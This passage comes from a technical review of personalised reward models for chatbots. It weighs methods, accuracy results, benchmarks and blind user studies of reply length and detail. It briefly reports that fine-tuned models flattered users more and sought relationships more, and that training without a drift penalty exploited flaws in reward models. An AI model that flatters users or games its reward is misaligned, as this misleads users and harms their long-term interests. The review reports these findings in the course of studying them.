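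To detect the failure, Kim and Kim invented an opposite for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected replies in all of that user's comparisons. When the method worked, the average value of *z* for the opposite user was roughly the negative of the original, and the spread stayed the same. When it failed, the two distributions were identical. Their repair adds a term to the training loss that enforces the first pattern:

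$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(s, s_{\text{swap}})\big).$$

Here μ is the list of averages, *s* is the list of log-variances, which measure spread, and η balances the two parts. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the term is zero when swapping the choices reverses μ and leaves *s* unchanged. The full method also allows distributions other than a bell curve for *z* and gives *z* less influence when the evidence about a user is weak.

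The repair makes the model use a person's choices, but it doesn't help identify the reasons for them. If someone chose two short, accurate replies over long, inaccurate ones, the invented user with opposite preferences would choose the long, inaccurate ones. The extra term places these two people at opposite ends of a scale, but the scale could measure either length or accuracy.

### Personal weights on shared rewards

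A more transparent design gives everyone the same small set of reward functions and gives each person their own weights:

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,\phi_k(x, y).$$

The regression in the previous section had the same form, but the researcher chose its properties, such as length and detail. Here the functions $\phi_k$ are learned from data, and none of them necessarily corresponds to length.

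This form can avoid the empty replies in Li and colleagues' test if the functions include length. If a reader's ideal length is 50 words and their dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from it, the reward for a reply of ℓ words is −(ℓ − 50)², which equals 100ℓ − ℓ² minus a constant. One function for length and another for its square can represent this reward, with weights of 100 and −1. Length alone is not enough, because the reward would then only rise or only fall as replies got longer.

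A new user requires only *K* weights, but even those are hard to estimate from a few comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta Reward Modeling, which learns starting weights $w_0$ that can be adapted to a user with little data. The method splits each training user's comparisons into two sets. An inner loop starts from $w_0$ and adjusts the weights to fit the first set. An outer loop then uses the adjusted weights to predict the second set, and updates both $w_0$ and the shared functions to improve those predictions. For a new user, only the inner loop runs, using the few comparisons that user supplies.

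The inner loop is simple enough to write out. If the model gave probability *p* to the reply that the user chose, one step with learning rate *a* changes the weights to

$$w \leftarrow w + a\,(1-p)\,\big[\phi(x, A) - \phi(x, B)\big].$$

The lower the probability the model gave to the user's choice, the more that choice changes the weights, with almost no change when the probability was close to 1. Each weight changes in proportion to the difference between the chosen and rejected replies' scores on the function it multiplies.

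In the outer loop, Cai and colleagues give more influence to users whose choices the adjusted model predicts badly. Minimising the average error instead would produce starting weights that mostly suit the majority. Their method resembles the max-min rule of Chakraborty and colleagues, and could help a minority who prefer terse answers. However, people who choose almost at random are also hard to predict, so the method may give extra influence to noise.

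### Summaries, examples and temporary weights

A system can describe a user in words instead of numbers, for example "wants short answers about code but full explanations about health". It can include this description in the prompt of the language model that scores replies, and the user can read and correct it.

There is no standard for what a good summary of a person should contain, so *RLPF* (2024) trains a language model to summarise a user's past activity and rewards it according to how well the summary supports predictions about that user. This requires no human-written summaries. A related method, PLUS, gives the summary to a reward model as an input and trains the summariser and reward model together. A summary *s* is then useful to the extent that it raises the log-probability of the user's recorded choices, log *P*(*A* ≻ *B* | *x*, *s*).

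Kirk and colleagues used written profiles without any such training. For some PRISM-X participants, they had GPT-4o condense the person's demographic details, stated preferences, conversations and ratings from 2023 into a short profile, which they added to the chatbot's instructions. (The section on experiments covers how people judged the result.) Because of PRISM's 50-word limit, such a profile could contain little about long answers unless the person had mentioned them.

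A system can also skip the summary and put the user's earlier comparisons directly in the prompt, which is called in-context adaptation. Sun and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which a reward is a weighted sum of known features φ. For *N* earlier choices, the network computes the average difference between chosen and rejected replies,

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\big[\phi(x_l, A_l) - \phi(x_l, B_l)\big],$$

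and predicts that the user will prefer reply *A* to reply *B* in a new pair with probability

$$\sigma\big(\bar d^{\,\top} U\,[\phi(x,A) - \phi(x,B)]\big),$$

where *U* is a table of numbers learned from other users. If length is the only feature, the network measures how much longer the chosen replies were on average and expects the same tendency to continue. One consequence is that two choices of a reply 300 words shorter than its rival lead to the same prediction as 200 such choices, because the average is the same. In the hand calculation, by contrast, each further choice added confidence. A full-sized language model isn't restricted to this rule, so it may do better.

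In full-sized models, reversing the recorded choices in the prompt left 86% of correct predictions unchanged, as the theory section reported. *Using Context Is Not Enough*, by Wang and colleagues, also found that the models were not simply ignoring the examples. In one dataset, adding the examples raised a model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before. If people who ask about code usually want short replies in the training data, a model could learn to predict that preference from their questions without using their choices.

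Their solution, preference-aligned test-time training, stores the choices in a small part of the model's own parameters. Let $k_A$ and $k_B$ be the model's internal representations of a chosen and a rejected reply, and let *v* be a direction derived from the part of the model that outputs the reward. Each choice changes a table of weights *W* to

$$W + \eta\, v\,(k_A - k_B)^{\top},$$

where η sets the size of the change. When the model later scores a new reply with representation *k*, the stored choices add η*v* multiplied by $k_A \cdot k - k_B \cdot k$. In other words, the change depends on how much more the new reply resembles the chosen reply than the rejected one. Reversing a choice reverses the change, so the model can't easily ignore what the user chose. The changes add up over several choices, and the model makes them while reading the examples, without the slower calculations of ordinary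 training. Each user's changes are separate, and everyone else's scores stay the same.

The methods that learn about a user differ in how much work a new arrival involves:

| Method | What the system keeps for each user | What a new user supplies | What the system then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | An embedding, or weights on shared ones | Nothing for the shared default; comparisons for a personal embedding | Further training for a personal embedding |
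| Variational and swap-guided preference learning | A distribution over *z* | A few comparisons | Runs the encoder |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Weights on shared reward functions | A few comparisons | Takes a few training steps on the weights |
| Written summaries | A text | Past activity or conversations | Writes the summary |
| In-context adaptation | The comparisons themselves | A few comparisons | Reads them again with each new pair |
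| Preference-aligned test-time training | Changes to some of the model's parameters | A few comparisons | Reads them once |

### When a few choices suggest the wrong preference

The hand calculation reached 98% after two choices because it assumed that the replies differed only in length and that a preference for short replies applies to everything. Suppose instead that both choices were about code. Half of all users have a single preference that covers every kind of task, and the other half have a separate, unrelated preference for each kind. The user is still 98% likely to want a short answer to the next question about code. For a question about health, the probability is only

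$$0.5 \times 98\% + 0.5 \times 40\% \approx 69\%.$$

If preferences about code and health were unrelated for everyone, the figure would still be 40%. If preferences about length are as specific as the survey answers Ahn and colleagues analysed, a system that learns from one kind of task will often be overconfident about others.

The system also learns very little from choices on tasks where nearly everyone wants the same length. Suppose that both choices were about currency conversions, for which every user's reward for the short reply is 3 units higher than usual. This exceeds the 2.2-unit gap that a user's own taste creates between the two lengths, so users who generally prefer short replies pick the short one 99.5% of the time, and users who generally prefer long ones still pick it 69% of the time. Each choice of the short reply then multiplies the odds that the user generally prefers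 short replies by 0.995/0.69, or about 1.44, instead of 9. Two such choices raise the probability from 40% to only 58%.

The same arithmetic applies if the short reply was also more accurate in both pairs, and accuracy is worth 3 units to every user. A system that doesn't account for this will assign 98% probability to its conclusion about the user's taste. For a new pair of equally accurate replies, it will predict that the user picks the short one 89% of the time, when the correct figure is 56%.

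Accuracy is the harder of these two problems to correct. A reward model can adjust for the kind of task because the prompt is part of its input. To adjust for accuracy, it has to detect the mistake in the long reply, which may require knowledge of the correct answer.

The update rule in Meta Reward Modeling shows how a good shared starting point can help. With two reward functions, one for brevity and one for accuracy, a user might pick a reply that is one unit better on both. If both weights start at zero, the model gives that choice a probability of 50%, and both weights rise equally, by half the learning rate. If the accuracy weight starts at 3 and the brevity weight at zero, the model gives the choice a probability of 95%, and the brevity weight rises by only about a tenth as much. This helps only if one of the learned functions tracks accuracy separately from length. When accuracy and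 length usually go together in the training data, a single function may represent both.

The same ambiguity affects the other methods. In test-time training, for example, the difference $k_A - k_B$ includes every difference between the model's representations of the two replies. If the chosen reply was shorter, more accurate and less hedged, the system will favour later replies that share any of these qualities. A user who chose it to avoid caveats may also get less explanation.

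Better comparisons would help more than additional ones of the same kind. If the user in the accuracy example picked the short reply once more, this time from a pair of equally accurate replies, the probability would rise from 58% to 93%. A system that chooses its own questions, as variational preference learning can, might look for such pairs, but it could still pick uninformative ones if its *z* mixes length with accuracy. Detail is harder to hold constant than accuracy or hedging, because shortening a reply usually means leaving something out. The 40-word and 300-word replies about rice both said the rice was unsafe, but only the long one listed the symptoms of food poisoning, and someone who picked it might have wanted only that list.

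## How well personalised reward models predict recorded choices

To test whether a reward model has learned a person's preferences, researchers set aside some of that person's choices, fit the model to the rest, and use it to score both replies in each pair they set aside. The model's accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the person chose the higher-scoring reply. Random guessing would average 50%. A pooled model, fitted to many people's choices together, usually does better than that because people share many preferences, so the benefit of personalisation is the gain in accuracy over the pooled model.

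Models are tested on hidden choices because they can memorise the ones they train on. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues reported 97% accuracy on training choices, but the best result in the table below for hidden choices from the same dataset is 64%. Perfect accuracy isn't a realistic target, since the small repeat-judgement study described earlier implied a ceiling of about 80%.

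### Results for people and for simulated users

Cai and colleagues ran this test on real raters. They kept 1,287 PRISM participants who had at least six conversations each, and 40 workers from the comparisons of Reddit summaries described earlier. They trained the model on half of the people, treated the rest as new users, and tested it on half of each person's choices. The Reddit workers had made about 3,750 choices each, far more than a chatbot could collect from one user, so they used only 100 or 150 per person for training and 50 for adapting to each new user. They averaged accuracy over people, so that everyone counted equally, and repeated the procedure with 20 random splits.

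The simulated users come from the tests of swap-guided preference learning by Kim and Kim.

| Dataset | Who made the choices | Pooled accuracy | Personalised accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,287 people, about 6 conversations each | 64.4% | 64.9% | 0.5 |
| Reddit summaries | 40 people, 100 training choices each (50 if new) | 67.8% | 68.8% | 1.0 |
| Reddit summaries | 40 people, 150 training choices each (50 if new) | 68.1% | 69.3% | 1.2 |
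| UltraFeedback | Simulated users of two types | 62.6% | 63.7% | 1.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Simulated users of four types | 57.4% | 62.2% | 4.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Simulated users of four types, 2 to 4 choices each (smaller model) | 56.9% | 58.1% | 1.2 |
| Pets | Simulated users of two types | 60.7% | 100% | 39.3 |

For the PRISM participants, personalisation led to one more correct prediction in every 200 choices. Cai and colleagues also tested six other personalised models on PRISM. These scored between 61.5% and 64.4%, and none beat the pooled model. On the Reddit summaries, with 100 training choices each, three of the six beat the pooled model, by at most half a percentage point.

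Most of the improvement came from learning what the raters had in common. A general-purpose reward model that had never seen PRISM predicted 59.5% of the choices. Fitting a pooled model to PRISM added 4.9 points, and personalising it added another 0.5. The corresponding gains for the Reddit summaries were 5.2 and 1.0 points.

Cai and colleagues report a slightly higher best accuracy for PRISM, 65.3%, which they describe as an improvement of 1.4%. This is a relative improvement, equal to 0.9 percentage points. Their best model also uses a newer base model than the pooled model does, so for a fair comparison the table uses their version with the older base model.

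When the researchers fitted each person's weights independently, without the learned starting point, accuracy on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below that of the pooled model, which is not personalised. They also found that two shared reward functions worked about as well as larger numbers. More functions should help if people's tastes in length, detail and hedging vary separately and the data are sufficient to detect this. These tastes may vary little, or six conversations may be too few to detect the differences.

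### Are some people harder to predict?

A personalised reward model can be much less accurate for some people than it is on average. Among new PRISM users, Cai and colleagues' model averaged 37.9% accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth, 43.9% for the worst fifth and 53.2% for the worst half. They attribute such low scores to users with unusual or inconsistent preferences, and designed their training method to improve predictions for these users.

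Chance could produce the same pattern. If the model had a 65% chance of predicting any choice correctly, whoever made it, and each person's three test conversations supplied ten choices, some people would score badly by chance. The tenth of people with the lowest accuracy would average about 37%, the lowest fifth about 44% and the lowest half about 53%, almost exactly as reported. The match depends on the assumed ten choices, because more choices per person would reduce the spread due to chance. Still, an accuracy of 38% among people selected for low accuracy isn't evidence that they have unusual tastes. A better check would use one set of choices to identify the people the model predicts badly, and another set to see whether it still predicts them badly.

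Removing the extra weight on hard-to-predict users lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for the worst tenth of users and by 0.4 points overall. The weighting therefore helped a little, but by about the same amount for nearly everyone.

### What a small gain can hide

A small average gain doesn't prove that people have similar tastes. In the 60/40 example in the theory section, a pooled model gets 58% of pairs right and a model that knows each person's preferred length gets 90% right. If only 5% of the pairs in a dataset differ mainly in length, and the models have these accuracies on them, knowing everyone's preferred length perfectly would add 32 points on those pairs but only 1.6 points to overall accuracy.

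PRISM's 50-word limit probably makes it an extreme case, so the half-point gain provides almost no evidence about preferences for length. The Reddit summaries are also short and have a similar weakness.

A personalised reward model can also predict choices better without capturing a person's taste, for example by using the subjects they ask about. This could happen with PRISM, because its participants wrote their own prompts. Wang and colleagues' test of reversing the recorded choices would help to detect it.

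### How researchers construct users

A simulated user usually has one assigned taste. The UltraFeedback tests used replies to a wide range of prompts, which GPT-4 had scored on several qualities. Kim and Kim assigned each simulated user one of those qualities and counted the reply with the higher score on it as that user's choice. The two-type version used helpfulness and honesty, and the four-type version added instruction-following and truthfulness. None of the types preferred short or long replies, unlike the simulated raters of Chakraborty, Jang, Li and their colleagues in earlier sections.

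The Pets dataset is even simpler. Its only prompt is a request to describe a pet, and the replies describe a bird, a dog, a cat or a rabbit. Both types of user rank the bird first and the rabbit last, and they differ only on whether the dog or the cat comes second. A user's type determines their full ranking, so a personalised model reaches 100% accuracy by identifying the type.

Simulated users are easier to predict than people because they are perfectly consistent, apply one taste to every subject, and come in only a few types, so a model sees many examples of each. Consistency alone has a large effect, according to the formula in the theory section. If half of users prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, knowing each user's type raises accuracy by 50 percentage points when users always choose the length they prefer, but by only 10 when they do so 60% of the time.

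Kim and Kim tried to make the task more realistic by randomly reversing a quarter of the simulated choices. Accuracy with four types fell only from 61.6% to 61.4% on the smaller of their two models. But random errors tend to cancel out over many users of the same type, so this doesn't test for real people who differ systematically from their assigned type, such as someone who wants short answers about code and long ones about health.

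Limiting the number of choices made a larger difference. When the smaller model had only two to four choices from each user, the gain from personalisation fell from 4.5 points to 1.2, about what Cai and colleagues found for the Reddit workers. So simulated users don't always produce large gains. Their gains in the table range from 1 to 39 points, depending on how the researchers designed the disagreement and how much they revealed about each user.

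### Two results that don't fit the comparison

Wang and colleagues report that preference-aligned test-time training outperforms competing methods by up to 5.85 points. This is their largest margin, not an average, and the competing methods include other personalised models, so it can't be compared with the gains over a pooled model in the table.

Sun and colleagues tested in-context reward adaptation on real people's choices about food. In an experiment from 2018, 42 participants each made between 60 and 200 choices between gambles that each gave one of two foods at random. With 16 earlier choices from a new group of people as examples, a small language model correctly predicted 63.1% of that group's other choices, and 70.5% when also given their response times. This supports the idea that response times carry information about how strongly people prefer something. Sun and colleagues did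 not report a pooled model for comparison. The inputs also included each participant's own ratings of the foods, so the model already had much of the personal information that it would have to infer from choices between chatbot replies.

### Personalized RewardBench

Another way to test reward models is to write pairs of replies that differ in how well they suit a particular user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 such pairs, each for a question from a different user. The questions concern arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, or society and culture. Each comes with a list of about five points that the user wanted an answer to cover. In one example, about a problem at work, the list includes communication with the user's supervisor. For each question, the language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one reply that followed the list and another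 that avoided it.

Five people then rated the replies from 1 to 5. The preferred replies averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 for covering the user's points, and the rejected ones between 1.4 and 1.5. The rejected replies also scored about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so Ma and colleagues are only roughly right that the two sets are equally good in general and differ only in personal fit. The raters were not the users who had asked the questions, so the labels record which reply matched a list, not which one the user would have picked.

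Ordinary reward models that give each reply a single score were right between 49% and 75% of the time, depending on the model and subject. Gemini-3-Flash, acting as a judge, had the best result without the user's list, 75.9% on lifestyle questions. With the list, it was right 98% to 99% of the time.

The models in the main test had no information about the user, so they could not have personalised their scores, although Ma and colleagues interpret the gap of more than 20 points as a failure to do so. A score of 76% therefore shows how often one user's wishes coincide with what a good answer would contain anyway. The tests that included the user's history are more informative. Adding the raw history to the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a guess at the list. Among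 the reward models that the researchers trained specifically for personalisation, none with access to user information scored above 70.5%, which is lower than the best ordinary models scored without it.

Style alone is enough to identify the preferred reply in some of the pairs. A simple classifier that used five measures, including the number of tokens and the average sentence length, picked the preferred reply 62% to 65% of the time. Another, which counted only common words such as "the" and "of", did about as well. An accuracy of 65% is well above chance and higher than that of several of the reward models. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that style is not a reliable shortcut, and they found that rewording all the replies changed the accuracy of ordinary reward models by at most 2.1 points. The preferred replies may have been consistently longer or shorter than the rejected ones,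 but a combined score for five measures doesn't show how much of the difference was length.

The benchmark comes closer to testing preferences for detail, but it tests which details users want, not how much detail they want. Someone who wants advice about a supervisor may want it in one sentence or in ten. Because each user has only one question, the benchmark also can't be used to test whether their preferences carry over to other questions.

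### Do higher scores lead to better replies?

A reward model is useful only if it leads a chatbot to write better replies. Cai and colleagues did not test this and list it as a limitation. Ma and colleagues tested it with six ordinary reward models. In one version, a small chatbot wrote 16 replies to each question and the reward model picked the best. In another, the researchers trained the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scored more highly. A larger language model then judged how well the replies covered each user's points.

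The rank correlation between the six reward models' benchmark scores and their performance was 0.26 when they picked replies and 0.37 when they guided training. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models came in the same order on both. Ma and colleagues call the relationship strong, and both figures are higher than those for an earlier personalised benchmark (0.14 at best). But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers point out that each model's accuracy is based on about a thousand pairs per subject. This makes the accuracies fairly precise, but the correlation is still based on only six models.

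One model accounts for most of the mismatch between the benchmark rankings and the rankings in the two tests of actual replies. It was the least accurate of the six on the benchmark, averaging 54%, but came second in both tests. The model that ranked first on the benchmark also ranked first in both tests.

Ma and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the original chatbot to zero, which lets training exploit any flaw in a reward model. Two of the six trained chatbots covered users' points less well than the untrained one. A small drift penalty might have changed the ranking, so the correlation of 0.37 may reflect how easily each reward model can be exploited as much as how well it captures personal preferences.

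### Personas and stereotypes

SynthesizeMe, a method from 2025, predicts a person's choices by first inferring what kind of person they are. A language model writes a persona based on their past choices, which then guides predictions about new replies. In tests by Cai and colleagues, the better version of SynthesizeMe predicted 64.4% of PRISM choices, the same as the pooled model.

Ma and colleagues had a language model summarise users' past questions as personas, including their interests and "stylistic tendencies". Adding these personas to a standard Bradley–Terry reward model did not reliably improve its accuracy on their benchmark, which rose by 1.4 to 2.7 points with one base model and fell by 1.0 to 2.6 points with a smaller one.

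Personas also make it easy to assign a length by stereotype. Suppose that most users prefer short answers, but that 55% of people who ask technical questions about machine learning prefer long ones. A system labels everyone who asks such questions an "AI professor" and sends them all long answers. If people choose the length they prefer 90% of the time, the system's accuracy in predicting this group's choices rises from 46% to 54%, so the label counts as a success on the standard test. Yet 45% of the group now get answers of the wrong length because of a subject they asked about. The system may also apply the label when they ask about unrelated subjects, such as dinner.

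The person's own choices can correct this quickly. With the same numbers, if someone the system takes to be a professor chooses a short reply over an otherwise identical long one just once, the probability that they prefer short answers rises from 45% to 88%. A system that never revises its first description of someone would miss this correction. To detect this, a test should compare how well predictions work when based on each person's own choices and when based on the average for everyone with the same persona. If the average predicts just as well, the system has learned about a group rather than an individual.

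### A test that would isolate length

None of these tests isolates length or detail. The PRISM and Reddit tests contain mostly short text, the UltraFeedback users care about other qualities, and the pairs in Personalized RewardBench differ in content and perhaps in style. Li and colleagues' simulated users chose purely by length, but their preferences were an assumption of the experiment.

A better test would use three kinds of reply pair. In the first, both replies would contain the same facts and the same amount of hedging, but one would be 60 words long and the other 120. In the second, the replies would be the same length but contain different amounts of relevant detail. In the third, only the hedging would differ. The same people would choose the reply they wanted for themselves, across several kinds of task, and judge some of the pairs again a week later, as in the repeat test described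 earlier.

Researchers would fit the models to choices from the first week and test them on new pairs from the second, with a separate score for each kind of pair. The pooled model should take the prompt as input, so that differences between tasks aren't counted as gains from personalisation. The repeated pairs would show how predictable people's choices are at best. Researchers could also replace each person's earlier choices with someone else's, which should remove any gain that came from information about that person.

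Such a study needn't be enormous. If 300 people each made 20 test choices and the two models disagreed on a fifth of them, a gain of 3 percentage points in accuracy would be about five times its standard error. The ratio would be lower if some people were much more predictable than others.

The researchers should also leave one kind of task out of each person's training data and test the model on it. If choices about code improved predictions about health, a single length preference for each person could work. If they improved only predictions about code, a system would need to learn a separate preference for each kind of task.

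## Experiments in which people judged the replies themselves

When a personalised reward model predicts only one more recorded choice in every 200, its user might clearly prefer the resulting replies or notice no difference. To find out, researchers have to let people talk to a chatbot fitted to them and compare it with one fitted to everybody. Kirk and colleagues did this in PRISM-X, where the 530 returning participants compared four models without knowing which was which.

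### Four models compared blind

The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with no further training. The researchers made the pooled model by training the base model on all the PRISM choices, using direct preference optimisation. They made the individually fitted model with P-DPO, so each participant talked to a version with an embedding learned from their own 2023 ratings. The prompted model had no extra training, but its instructions included a description of the participant. The researchers randomly varied whether this description gave only demographic facts or also a summary of the person's preferences, and whether the prompted model had 8 billion or 70 billion parameters.

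Participants talked to the models about a subject of their choice, something that reflected their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had no conversations specifically about wellbeing, so that domain tested whether any advantage carried over to new material. In each domain, participants typed one message, saw all four replies side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. They also stated the most they would hypothetically pay per week for each model, up to $10.

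| Model | Share of first choices | Average length of first reply | Rating compared with base | Weekly payment compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually fitted | 31.8% | about 355 characters | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | about 355 characters | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 306 characters | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 262 characters | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

If nobody had a preference, each model would get 25% of first choices. Both fine-tuned models beat the base model on every measure in the table, and their advantage did not detectably depend on the domain.

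Most of the improvement came from training on everybody's choices. On the rating scale, pooled training added 4.33 points and individual fitting added another 1.46, a small but statistically significant gain. Even after accounting for the model, the domain and how generously each person rated, a typical rating was about 22 points away from the expected value. In first choices, the odds of the individually fitted model beating the pooled one were 1.12 to 1, equivalent to winning 53% of direct comparisons. This difference just missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054). After longer conversations, people ranked the individually fitted model above the pooled one 51% of the time (confidence interval 49% to 53%).

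The 1.46-point gap between the two fine-tuned models also depends on how the analysis handles technical failures. In about 6.7% of conversations, a participant got an error message in place of a reply, and the pooled model failed more often than the others. An error in the first reply lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for errors statistically. When they removed the conversations that contained an error, the gap fell to 0.90 points. Among the 399 participants who saw no errors, it was 0.41. With a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, neither gap is distinguishable from zero. The lead in first choices doesn't shrink in the same way, so individual fitting may still have helped slightly.

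Even if the lead is real, it might not come from personalisation, because P-DPO differs from ordinary direct preference optimisation in its training as well as in its embeddings. Having participants try the individually fitted model with somebody else's embedding would have tested this, but none did.

Participants also picked the first reply that felt most personalised to them, and in 79.4% of trials it was the one they liked most. The pooled model beat the base model on this question too, although it had no information about the individual. Participants did not detectably favour the individually fitted model over the pooled one (p = 0.22). People often seem to call a reply personalised because they like it, so a survey that asks users whether a chatbot feels adapted to them may mostly measure general quality.

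Participants liked the model less on average when it was prompted with a description of the user than when it was not. The kind of description may have mattered, though it made no detectable difference to first choices or rankings. The prompted model's average rating was 52 when the description contained only demographic facts and 59 when it included a summary of the user's preferences, which was about the same as the base model's rating. Oddly, the 70-billion-parameter version won fewer first choices than the small one. This result is weak evidence about products that personalise in the same way, because Kirk and colleagues did not optimise the prompts and expect prompting to work better with the strongest commercial models.

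### How much of the preference was for length

The models that people preferred also wrote more, which could partly explain the results. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply went with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen (see the earlier section on default lengths). The fine-tuned models' first replies were 49 characters longer than the base model's, which at that rate would multiply their odds by $1.57^{0.49} \approx 1.25$. The prompted model's were 44 characters shorter than the base model's, which would multiply its odds by about 0.82.

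| Model | Odds of being chosen, relative to base | Odds expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Individually fitted | 1.46 | 1.25 |
| Pooled | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Prompted | 0.80 | 0.82 |

On this reckoning, length accounts for nearly all of the prompted model's deficit, most of the pooled model's advantage and a little over half of the individually fitted model's. (The calculation gives length the credit for anything else that longer replies tend to have, such as more specific content, so it probably overstates the effect.)

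Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added length to their regressions. The individually fitted model still did significantly better than the base model on first choices, rankings and ratings. The pooled model's advantage shrank more, and the prompted model no longer did significantly worse on choices or rankings. They conclude that individual fitting has benefits beyond producing longer text.

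That conclusion needs some care, because the extra benefit of individual fitting is the small gap between the two fine-tuned models, not the advantage of either over the base model. The researchers give a single average length for both fine-tuned models. If the two wrote equally long replies, adjusting for length would reduce their advantages over the base model by about the same amount, and the pooled model would keep less of its advantage only because it started with a smaller one.

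Over whole conversations, the association with length was weaker, and the odds of being ranked first were 1.15 times as high for each extra 100 characters. This association is also harder to interpret, because people may talk longer to a model they already like and so receive more text from it. First replies avoid this problem because every model answered the same message.

The replies also covered a narrow range of lengths, averaging between 262 and 355 characters (roughly 45 to 60 words), partly because of PRISM's 50-word limit. The results can't be extended much beyond that range. If every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a reply being chosen by 1.57, people would choose a 400-word reply about 13,000 times for every time they chose a 50-word one.

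Fine-tuning changed other traits as well as length. On ten-point scales, an automated grader scored the fine-tuned models 0.50 points higher for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking (presenting themselves more as a friend than as a tool). People gave higher ratings to replies with more of either trait, even at the same length, so the replies they prefer in a short conversation may not serve them well over months.

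### How much people differ in their liking for length

The main PRISM-X analyses estimate one effect of length for all participants, although the rating model does account for some people giving higher ratings than others (their personal averages have a standard deviation of about 12 points). Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed the original PRISM ratings, letting the effect of length vary from person to person.

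One analysis covered 29,347 first replies, with a median length of 57 words, rated by 1,396 people. Among replies to the same message, a reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on average, after adjusting for which model wrote it and for eleven other features of the text. Some people use more of the rating scale than others, so the ratings were then rescaled. The average effect of length on the new scale was 0.23, and the standard deviation of the effect between people was 0.17.

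If these personal effects follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people have an effect between 0.06 and 0.40, and about 9% prefer the shorter reply when everything else is equal. People differ considerably in how strongly they prefer longer replies, but nearly all prefer them within this range of lengths. This shared preference may help to explain why individual fitting added so little in PRISM-X.

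Chen and colleagues also estimated how much people differ in their reactions to detail and hedging. They counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words as a rough measure of factual detail at a given length, and the effect of this measure had a standard deviation of 0.09 between people. Phrases in which a model refused a request or pointed out that it was an AI lowered ratings by 2.14 points on average, or roughly 0.09 on the rescaled measure. The standard deviation of this effect between people was 0.12, which is larger than the average effect. Cautious phrases and caveats had almost no average effect (0.05 points).

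The researchers found that people differ, but they could not reliably tell who prefers what. When they split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated that person's tastes from each, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only about 0.02. This doesn't contradict the differences they found, because simulations with differences of the estimated size, and with as few conversations per person as PRISM has, gave a correlation of only 0.04 for length. Another method that makes fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm that people have lasting differences in the effect of length.

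With about six conversations per person, personal information therefore did little to improve predictions. The most helpful kind raised accuracy on unseen choices by 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model raised it by 1.11 points. Cai and colleagues' half-point gain on PRISM, described in the previous section, is larger but supports much the same conclusion.

The most helpful information was what participants had written about their conversations. A text search found that 24% of participants had asked for longer answers at least once and 7% for shorter ones, which is unsurprising because the models were meant to stop at 50 words. The search missed most such requests, so the true shares are probably higher. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length when they rated later replies, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it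 more. The qualities that people ranked highest in the survey, such as factuality or creativity, did not detectably predict how much they valued length.

### Simulated twins

Simulated users are cheaper than returning participants, and many of the personalisation methods described earlier have been tested only on simulated users. Kirk and colleagues checked how well they work by giving each participant a simulated twin. They supplied GPT-4o with the person's demographic details, their written instructions for an AI and their description of their own values. In one version, the twin read the person's four conversations and then ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

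The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare a twin's ranking with the person's. Four models form six pairs, and tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and random ones average 0. As a benchmark for consistency, the researchers compared each person's ranking with the order implied by that person's ratings in the same trial.

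| Who or what ranked the models | Average tau | Same favourite as the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person, through their own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Twin that read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |

A tau of 0.22 means that the twin and the person agreed on about 61% of pairs. Some of that agreement requires no knowledge of the individual, because most people liked the fine-tuned models. Always guessing the overall order of the four models would give a tau of about 0.18, estimated from the share of comparisons that each model won. The twins that read the real conversations did slightly better than this fixed guess, and those that held their own conversations did worse.

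Yet the twins looked accurate as a group. Estimates of each model's overall popularity from the twins' rankings correlated at 0.98 or more with estimates from people's rankings, though this correlation rests on only four models. The twins also favoured longer replies about as much as people did. A developer could therefore use them to learn that people on average like somewhat longer replies, but would learn almost nothing about which people do. But the twins that read real conversations ranked the pooled model above the individually fitted one, whereas people ranked them the other way round, so even the group result was wrong on the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

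Position bias helps explain why the twins were accurate about groups but not about individuals. When a twin held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as the best in 44.9% of trials and the model listed last in only 7.2%. People mildly preferred the last position. The researchers shuffled the order, so the twins' bias mostly cancelled out in the totals, but it still made many individual predictions wrong.

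The twins were also much more alike than the people they represented, and they tended to raise general policy questions where people brought up current or politically sensitive events. A test population like this will understate how much real users differ. GPT-4o is an old model and the researchers gave it only a simple profile, so a newer model with a fuller profile may do better. It would still need to beat the fixed guess by a clear margin before anyone could use it to judge a personalised system.

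### Experiments that change how a chatbot talks

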